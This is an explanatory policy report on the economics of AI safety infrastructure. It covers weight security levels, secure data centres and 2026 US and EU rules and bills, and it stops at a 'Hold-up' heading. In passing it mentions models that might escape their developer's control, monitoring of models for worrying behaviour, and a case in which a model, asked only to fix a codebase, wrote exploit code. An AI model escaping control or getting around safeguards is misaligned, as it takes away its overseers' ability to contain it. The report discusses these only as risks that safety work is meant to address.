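# Will AI developers pay for costly safety infrastructure before a licensing regime exists?

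## What is safety infrastructure, and which of its costs are sunk?

Safety infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of durable facilities, hardware, software systems and standing organisations whose main purpose is to prevent or contain severe harm from AI. Examples include a data centre that can keep out a foreign intelligence service and an independent body that tests dangerous models. The most likely buyers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to decide whether to buy it while no licence or permit sets out what they must build or what they may do once they have built it.

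An AI developer planning its next data centre can pay now for a site that would withstand a state's hackers and spies. Or it can build an ordinary site and wait for a regulator to decide whether the stronger kind is compulsory, and whether owning one earns the company anything, such as permission to train a larger model. Building the stronger site early is attractive if the threat is real. But if the eventual rule requires something different, or never comes, the company will have paid for shielding and guardrooms that nobody else wants. How much it loses depends on what it bought.

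### The basic terms

A homeowner faces the same problem on a smaller scale if she wants to turn her garage into a flat for tourists while the town council is still arguing about holiday lets. The work costs £40,000. If the plan fails, she can recover perhaps £15,000 of value by selling the furniture and using the new bathroom herself. The remaining £25,000, most of it for fire doors and a fireproof wall, is her *sunk cost*, the part of an investment that the investor cannot recover by selling or reusing what she bought.

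Suppose the council eventually adopts a *licensing regime*, or permit regime. It forbids letting without prior permission, and each permission states the owner's duties (how many fire doors she must fit) and her rights (how many nights a year she may let). Until the council votes, she lives with *regulatory uncertainty*. She does not know which rules will apply, when, to whom, or what they will require, so she may well fit the wrong doors. Even a licence is worth little if the council can cancel it next spring, so she also wants *security of tenure*, the assurance that her right will last long enough to recover the investment and that others will respect it.

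The fireproof wall raises a separate difficulty, because it mainly protects the neighbours. Even if the council clearly announced that the wall was optional, ending her uncertainty, she would still have little reason to pay for it. A clear and lasting rule removes uncertainty, but the lack of private reward remains an obstacle until somebody either requires the wall or pays for it.

AI developers face both uncertainty and a market failure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes the cost of uncertainty in its work on power for data centres. When investors cannot predict how long a permit will take, they demand a higher return, and fewer projects get funded. IFP treats weak security at AI companies as a market failure. The public has a strong interest in keeping powerful models away from hostile states, but developers are racing each other, and a company that spends enough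 to stop state-backed hackers risks falling behind. Security researcher Sella Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if a foreign power plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer.

### The main kinds, and what a company could reuse

Five kinds of safety infrastructure recur in the technical and policy literature. The table's last column is a judgement based on how each technology works, because nobody appears to have published resale values for any of them.

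| Kind | What the money buys | Who benefits | What keeps its value if rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Secure buildings and networks, chips with built-in encryption, vetted staff | The firm and the public; rivals only indirectly | Chips and software, mostly; shielding and site layout, hardly |
| Isolated environments for risky training and testing | Separate computers and networks, controlled access | The public and outside companies; the firm, by avoiding accidents | The computers; little of the work of separating them |
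| Monitoring of internal AI use | Logging software, storage, analysts | The firm and the public | Most of it |
| Outside evaluation capacity | Assessors, test methods, secure access to models | The public and regulators; honest rivals | Skills; the organisation itself only if regulators use it |
| Hardware for verifying agreements | Tamper-resistant devices, testbeds, specially designed data centres | All parties to an agreement; a lone buyer hardly at all | Little, unless an agreement exists |

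Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why thieves want them. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief pays only the running cost and can ignore the developer's restrictions on use. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to protect weights, which helps explain why weight security is among the shared components that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies across a dozen company policies.

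Some of that protection now comes with the chips. Current processors from NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, can encrypt a model while it runs and prove to a remote party that the machine is in an approved state. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal speed with the protection on. This is the vendor's own benchmark and covers running models, not training them, but it suggests that little of this cost is sunk, because the same chip can do ordinary work whatever the rules turn out to be. By contrast, the cost of adding radio-frequency shielding, guarded entry chambers and rooms laid out around a network with no outside connection to a building is largely sunk, because another technology company would pay nothing extra for these features. A defence or intelligence agency might, so their resale value depends on a single kind of customer.

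Developers can use isolated environments to train and test models that might attack other systems or try to escape control. Isolation benefits the developer, since an accident would embarrass it and could expose it to legal claims, but it also protects many people who are not its customers. The computers inside are usually ordinary, so a company that no longer needed the isolation could return them to general use. It could not recover the engineering work or the research time lost to the restrictions.

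Monitoring is the easiest kind of safety infrastructure for a company to justify on business grounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a plan to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by staff or models. A company can use the same logs to investigate a theft or a failed training run, and it could adapt them to almost any reporting rule. Much of the spending goes to wages and storage, which the company can cut later.

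No one in particular is responsible for building outside evaluation capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one frontier developer's regulatory blueprint relies on private assessors who would have to start from scratch. With only about five frontier developers to assess, a government-run service might be faster and more independent, and policymakers have yet to choose between the two. Whether a private assessment firm is worth founding depends on that choice. If the government took over the job, the firm's staff could find other work, but its secure premises and its arrangements for access to models would have few other uses. No single developer has much reason to build this capacity either, because a trustworthy assessor would help its competitors just as much.

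Verification hardware would let rival companies or states check each other's compliance with an agreement, for instance on how they use their computing power. IFP recommends shared hardware testbeds, a fully verifiable data centre and public research programmes to develop the techniques. Some of the hardware overlaps with the chip features described above and would keep its value. The rest is worth something only once an agreement exists and others have installed compatible equipment, so both obstacles are most severe here.

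### RAND's security levels

The first kind, the protection of model weights, at least has a common scale. RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, defines five security levels by the type of attacker a system can probably stop.

- **SL1** stops amateurs.
- **SL2** stops most professional but opportunistic attackers.
- **SL3** stops criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
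- **SL4** stops most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states.

SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop much the same attackers, but SL5 assumes they want the weights more. RAND defines SL4 around operations that leading states can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 around the handful that the most capable states prioritize. The standard-setters for SL5 describe such a top-priority operation as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

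The sunk share of the cost probably rises with each security level, as spending shifts from settings and procedures that a firm can revise to buildings and hardware that it cannot. At SL3, a company reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, limits their access to a narrow software interface, runs a programme against insider threats and keeps two independent layers of security. Most of this is policy, software and staff. SL4 requires four layers, and because software alone can no longer be trusted at the critical points, the company needs hardware protection there, which may change how it sets up its data centres. RAND expects significantly larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience at this level. Anthropic now recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole but does not commit to it unilaterally. SL5 requires eight layers. Except where the model is serving users, the weights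 must sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, under protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, and hardware must come from the company itself or an extremely reliable source.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, the top of the scale, was "currently not possible" for anyone, and that achieving all of it would likely require help from the national security community. Companies would need more than money, because they lack the state's experience of the most sophisticated attackers and cannot issue security clearances. Nevo, who led the RAND study, notes that the US government has held back some of its technology against physical tampering, and he considers a highly secure AI data centre unlikely without government support. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), head of the main SL5 effort, said that SL5 would need industry and government to work together, "unlike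 security level four and below". Her informal guess at the time was that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3.

RAND has since partly revised its judgement. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that run models after training, and concludes that they could be built today with proven technologies. They would have to operate under tight limits, with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the limits make them unsuitable for general use. The older judgement has not been overturned for a frontier developer's main work, which is training new models and changing its software every day.

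The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how much security is enough at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a determined major state. Regulators who consulted them could therefore write very different rules. They might also decide to protect something other than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel five-level scale for the methods and know-how behind a model. Secure storage for weights does little to protect these, because an employee can sometimes give them away in a brief conversation.

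The candidate standards also lack legal force. At a workshop on AI data centre security held by NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, an SL5 standard and RAND's SL3 standard were presented in the same session. NIST has also published its own draft guidance, which is open for comment until 25 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, the final text may be written into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications were. A developer building a data centre this autumn therefore has to guess which requirements will eventually apply.

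### Published costs and timetables

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for SL4. The only public estimate for SL5 seems to be Nevo's. He writes that full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions in funding", under government ownership, but gives no breakdown. The figure apparently covers whole data centres, most of whose cost a developer would incur anyway. The UK government seems to lack figures too. Its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026), asked industry what such protections cost, which of them a company can add later, who would buy them and what level of investment is appropriate.

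The missing number is how much more a secure facility costs than an ordinary one. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary data centre costs $10 billion and an SL5 version with the same computing power costs $12 billion. If no rule ever rewards the stronger design, the company still owns a working data centre. It has lost the extra $2 billion, minus whatever a security-minded customer would pay for the features, plus the value of any everyday usefulness the building loses because of them. Waiting for a regulator would be hard to defend on cost grounds if the true premium is 2%, but easy if it is 50%.

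Estimates of time are better. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from an existing NIST catalogue, and is meant to let a company put them in place within six to twelve months. SL4 seems to have no published timetable.

The dates for SL5 come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from frontier developers, data centre operators and government specialists. Its original mission, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, was to let US developers activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the Task Force's first draft standard, sets a target of 2028 or 2029, with activation within six months. The team has since become a separate laboratory and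 is working with frontier developers on prototype data centres, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for research fellows. These dates are goals, and the draft leaves large questions open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government.

The short activation period depends on long preparation. Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to items that take years and so cannot be added at short notice, such as construction, hardware procurement and building specialist teams. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so an AI developer has to press for them before the chip's design is final. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* likewise finds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it.

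Waiting therefore has a sunk cost too. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* in April 2025 that dozens of data centre sites could become "stranded assets" if nobody can upgrade them to the necessary security. Harris's phrase may overstate the loss, since owners could still use these sites for less sensitive work, but an owner that had planned to train frontier models there would lose much of what it paid for.

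A company does not have to commit the full sum at once. Nevo and RAND both favour small pilot facilities that run finished models before attempting a full-scale site, and a pilot would also produce the missing cost figures. But to have the option of SL5 in 2028, a developer must settle the site, shielding and hardware first, and apart from general-purpose chips, these would be the hardest purchases to reuse. The software and procedures that it could adapt to almost any rule can wait until last.

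## What do the rules of late 2026 require, and what do they leave undefined?

As of December 2026, frontier developers in the United States and the European Union must disclose much about how they manage severe risks, and officials in both places have ways to stop a model that alarms them. Neither has enacted a licensing regime that specifies what a developer must build and what it may then do. Several proposals in Congress would move the United States towards one, but their sponsors disagree about who would grant licences and on what conditions.

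The homeowner with the garage flat could face four kinds of rule. A duty to disclose would make her post her fire plan on the door. A duty to be audited would make her hire an inspector to check that she follows the plan. An ad hoc power to stop could let a council officer lock the flat on a Friday evening because he has heard something worrying. A licence would let her rent out the flat for 120 nights a year until 2036 once she fits two fire doors of a stated type. With the licence, she can work out which doors to buy and what they will earn her. The officer's power may leave her worse off than having no rule at all, since she can spend the full £40,000 and still find the flat locked.

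### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The framework has to cover the protection of unreleased model weights, but the statute sets no level of protection. A company that honestly described an SL2 system and ran it as described would apparently comply. Compliance does not earn a developer permission to release a model, because California requires none. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation,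 which is small next to the price of a data centre.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, is much like California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, so they will need staff who can spot incidents and write them up quickly. The cost is in wages, and little of it is sunk. Again, developers gain no right to train or release anything.

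California's SB 813 proposed a different kind of reward. In its original 2025 form, the bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private standards bodies, and a developer that volunteered for certification by one of them would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. This would have given developers a private reward for safety, because they could have weighed the cost of a safer design against lower expected legal costs. It would have done less to reduce uncertainty, because a defence in court would not have protected a developer from an official who wanted the model withdrawn.

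The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to build safety infrastructure. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. How much security this requires depends heavily on the meaning of "adequate". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lets developers choose which attackers they intend to stop, as long as they include outsiders who do not work for a state and the company's own insiders. On RAND's scale, that minimum looks more like SL3, which is mostly policy, software and staff, than like SL5.

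The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. A provider that follows the code can cite this as evidence of compliance, but the Commission does not grant an approval that would bind it later.

The American state laws may not last in their present form. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 4 December, lawmakers had still not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

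### How Washington restricted two releases

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes how the order works. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, leads work on a classified test of cyber capabilities, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive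 Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14.

The scheme was voluntary but still hard to plan for. Ropes & Gray noted that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and the public cannot comment on them as it would on an ordinary federal standard. The firm also expected that the scheme could become risky to refuse if most companies joined.

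Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, sending Anthropic an export control directive that barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The law firm alert Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* treats the shutdown as a warning to any business that builds on such models.

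The trigger seems to have been a way around one of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's account, reported by the South African news site TechCentral, Amazon researchers had simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, after negotiations that the company said had no rules or protocol.

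OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government acted against Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI launched the model to only a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a firm critic of the president, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

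The best-known version of the licensing charge is in *What Should Be Done*, a June essay in Hyperdimensional by Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan. The essay, which carries a disclaimer that it does not speak for OpenAI, argues that the order had created an involuntary approval regime, regardless of its wording. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials themselves, knew the requirements. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release unless they had a standard that made them comfortable approving it. That prediction was too strong, since both models reached the public within weeks, but nobody published a standard that explained why they could be released.

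Ball also said that such delays reduce the return on investment, because developers earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that window is six months long, Fable's 19-day suspension used up about a tenth of it. He added that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a short list of approved American firms.

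If Anthropic understood the government correctly, the Fable dispute was about what users could get the model to do, not whether spies could steal its weights. A data centre built to SL5 would therefore not have kept the model on the market. Better testing before release might have helped, but only if Anthropic and the government had agreed on how serious such a flaw was.

The administration's order, however, calls the review scheme voluntary, and its directive to Anthropic cited national security authorities. Sriram Krishnan, the administration's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs. Officials have since emphasized the companies' own responsibility more, including in the voluntary accord that six chief executives signed with the president on 29 September. Jay Clayton, the director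 of national intelligence, now heads a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal AI policy. In October he said that a company is responsible if its product hacks somebody, and that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He is considering mandatory incident reporting. His group's report is due about 1 February 2027. Its subjects include standards for advanced models and the possible harms of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

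The review framework remained secret when the administration reportedly completed it in early August. Developers had seen the government apply a review procedure, but the public record did not show what would satisfy it.

### The designs that would replace it

The argument for licensing predates these events. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller case. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that copies can spread quickly. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore act too late. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that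 officials could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, which might include licences to deploy or even to train the most capable models.

A licence of this kind could in principle deal with both the investor's problems. If every frontier developer had to meet the same security standard, none would fall behind its rivals by paying for it, and if that standard were published with a fixed term, developers would also know what to build. But an agency can easily provide the first benefit without the second, for example by requiring every developer to seek approval and then deciding each case individually.

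Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules on 10 June, two days before the directive reached his company. Turan (2026) reported for Anadolu Agency that Amodei wanted the government to test frontier models as it tests aircraft, and to have legal authority to block or reverse the release of any that failed.

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would pay for it, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan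 within a day or so. Its weak point, according to TechCentral, is that a pass would leave the government's export control powers untouched, so a developer could pass the published test and still receive another export control letter.

Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a similar plan, for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC, partly because AI companies had complained that the government's interventions were ad hoc. The plan was then with the White House chief of staff, and the president had not reviewed it. Nobody had settled which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do.

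Anthropic then wrote its own bill and showed it to members of Congress in the autumn. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The disaster would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the block was justified, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

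The draft would give developers some of the security that a licence is supposed to provide, by narrowing the grounds on which officials could take a model off the market and making them prove their case. It would not be a licence, because developers would not need approval before release. These limits would have made the June directive much harder to issue. The draft does less to define what a developer has to build, because an outside evaluator's verdict on a safety plan could still depend on judgement.

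### What reached Congress by December

The proposals that gained ground in the autumn differed from the FINRA-style plans. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three they considered serious on 4 December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would still rely on private testers, in the form of independent verification organisations.

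The July 2026 version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed public text. It would license verifiers but would not require developers to hold a licence. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to publish a risk framework and pay for an annual audit of its compliance. "Very large" developers, for which those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also face assessments by the licensed verifiers. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. The bill's central test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A security engineer could not work out from that test how much shielding a building needs. The text on weight security, like California's, requires a developer to describe its practices but does not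 set a required level of security. The bill would also let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since rewritten the bill. The July version would have barred states from adding obligations in several areas, but her November outline would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes as of Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

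Two other proposals set time periods that would matter to an investor. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require NSA review before release but limit it to 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan is modelled on the supervision of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the charters' term as ten years, and that is long enough to recover the cost of a building. But high-risk systems would need separate approval, and companies could own AI systems or AI infrastructure but not both, so a developer with its own data centres might have to sell them.

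| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | What a complying developer would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by one of its two authors | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Release without prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft | Commerce secretary | Release if the model meets federal standards and the secretary does not block it |
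| MONITOR Act | New Senate proposal | The new regulator, by refusing approval | Approval to release a particular model |
| American AI Security Act | Referred to House committees | NSA review, with a deadline | Release after review, or after a missed deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with lawmakers | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release unless the court halts it |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, with no bill introduced | Charter authority and federal testers | A ten-year charter, plus approval for each high-risk system |

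The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to a full licensing regime, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act stronger because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028, too late to guide the design of a secure site that a developer hoped to open that year.

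A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers keep the technical ability to shut down their largest systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, hoped to pass it by the end of the year. Developers would have to build some things to comply, but mostly software and procedures that they could adapt to later rules.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and he has resisted measures he thinks would slow the industry. AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas would be included in a final law.

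### The case against licensing

Critics of licensing worry most about who would write the rules. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, responded to that year's proposals by arguing that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build the best models. He argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Later events have given some support to the worry about regulatory capture. The head of a frontier developer made one of the leading proposals for a standards body, and another developer has drafted legislation. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to the companies would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to act.

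Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and Anthropic's framework covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These exemptions should spare most small companies the cost of compliance, but large companies could still shape the test around what they already do. A developer that had built an expensive secure site would have an obvious reason to lobby for making its own design compulsory, even if better designs existed.

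Open developers, which publish their weights for anyone to download, have a harder problem that exempting small firms would not solve. Hassabis would apply his tests to open and closed models alike once they reached the frontier. But no one can recall published weights, so an open developer cannot promise to withdraw a model or patch every copy. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. A strict regulator might reasonably refuse to allow some of these releases, but the drafters should defend such refusals as a decision against open publication at the frontier.

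Foreign competition also complicates licensing, mainly because an American licence would bind American companies first. Hassabis does not explain how his standards body would compel Chinese developers to take part. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that rivalled more expensive American systems, David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by seeking government approval of models. But one strong Chinese release soon after a few weeks of American restrictions is poor evidence that the restrictions caused it.

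Others fear the abuse of a licensing power more than its cost. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the export control order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient. The left-leaning Center for American Progress raised a similar concern, that a president could block one company's model and clear that of a competitor in which his family has invested. It recommended mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Both groups object to secret discretion, and a licence with published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of that objection.

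Ball's Hyperdimensional essay raises an objection that better procedure would not remove. He thought that people learn what works in AI safety largely by releasing models and watching how the public uses them, and that a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. If he is right, a regulator can either keep revising the standard, so that a company may install the wrong equipment, or hold it fixed long enough for the company to recover its investment and accept that some of it will be out of date. Buildings and software probably need different treatment, because methods for getting around a model's safeguards change much faster than methods for getting through a wall.

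### What an investor still cannot know

A developer deciding this month whether to pay the extra $2 billion for the SL5 data centre in the earlier illustration could not look up the standard it would have to meet. RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are not law, the EU requires "adequate" security, and the federal review criteria are secret. An engineer could make a sensible guess about walls and shielding, but not about whether a regulator would accept private vetting of staff.

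The start date could fall anywhere from a few months after a new federal law passes to late 2028 or later, and Congress may not pass one. It is also undecided whether money spent before then would count towards the requirements.

The developer also couldn't say what the site would entitle it to do. Most of the proposals concern the release of a particular model, and the Fable dispute suggests that a company with a very secure site could still fail a test of what its model can do. For the investment to pay off, someone would have to tie permissions to site security, for instance by allowing a developer to train more capable models at a site that met SL5.

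It is just as unclear how long any such right would last. Jayapal's ten-year term is a rare exception. An approval for one model may be worth little after six months, when competitors have caught up, but a developer has to recover the cost of the building over many years and several generations of models.

Hassabis would have developers fund the testing body, Jayapal would charge for charters, and the FRONTIER Act would have developers hire their own auditors. These arrangements cover the cost of checking, but developers would still have to pay for shielding and guardrooms themselves.

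## When does a company gain by waiting, and when by paying early?

A developer that builds a secure site before it knows what standard it will have to meet gives up the chance to build later with better information. It can still work out what that chance is worth, which economists call the *option value of waiting*, and should count it as part of the cost of building now.

### The arithmetic of waiting

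Suppose a secure facility costs 100. If the regulator eventually recognises it, for instance by letting the owner train larger models there, the facility is worth 180 to the company. If the regulator does not, it is worth 40, the amount the company can recover by selling parts of it or putting them to ordinary use. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the example ignores interest.

A company that builds now spends 100 and ends up with 180 if the regulator recognises the design or 40 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the company gains 10 on average. If it waits for the regulator's decision, it builds only if the design is recognised, so it gains 80 half the time and spends nothing the other half. Waiting therefore yields 40 on average, 30 more than building now, and the company should wait unless having the facility in the meantime is worth more than 30.

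The 30 comes entirely from the case where the regulator does not recognise the facility. If the regulator does recognise it, a company gains 80 whether it built early or late. If not, the early builder loses 60 and the company that waited loses nothing, and half of 60 is 30. The company therefore needs to know only how likely it is that the facility won't be recognised and how much it would lose if that happened. Raising the value of a recognised facility from 180 to 500 would not change the result, because a company that waits would also get the 500.

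The more of its money the company can recover, the less it gains by waiting:

| Recovered in the bad case | Average gain from building now | Average gain from waiting | What having the facility in the meantime must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 40 | More than 30 |
| 70 | 25 | 40 | More than 15 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | More than 0 |

A company therefore risks little by buying encrypted chips or logging software early, but it has good reason to hesitate before buying shielding. In the earlier illustration, an SL5 data centre cost $2 billion more than an ordinary one. If the extra features had the same odds and recovery rate as the facility here, having them early would need to be worth more than $600 million to the developer to justify the purchase.

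Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analyzed a more general case in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). In their model, a project's value and cost keep changing unpredictably, so the company never knows everything. They found that, on reasonable assumptions, a company should wait until the project is worth about twice what it costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) became the standard textbook on the subject, argued that a government may discourage investment by debating at length how to encourage it, because companies will wait for the outcome.

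Waiting is worthwhile, however, only if the company will learn something. If a regulator kept its criteria secret and companies could discover them only by building a site and applying, a developer that waited two years would know no more than when it started. It should then build, because building would bring an average gain of 10 and not building would bring nothing.

The example also assumes that a company loses nothing by building late, but a secure site takes years to complete. If the facility would earn the company 10 a year from the start, and the company expects that waiting would leave it without the facility for more than three years, it should begin at once. A long delay in Washington can therefore make building early more attractive, provided the facility is useful without a licence.

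A company can also pay early for only part of the facility. Suppose design and site work cost 20 and construction costs 80. If the company pays the 20 now and the 80 only after the regulator recognises the design, it gains 30 on average. That is 10 less than it would gain by waiting, because half the time the regulator doesn't recognise the design and the company loses the 20. If the regulator does recognise it, the company can open sooner, so paying early for design and site work makes sense if a faster opening is worth more than 10 on average.

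### Hold-up

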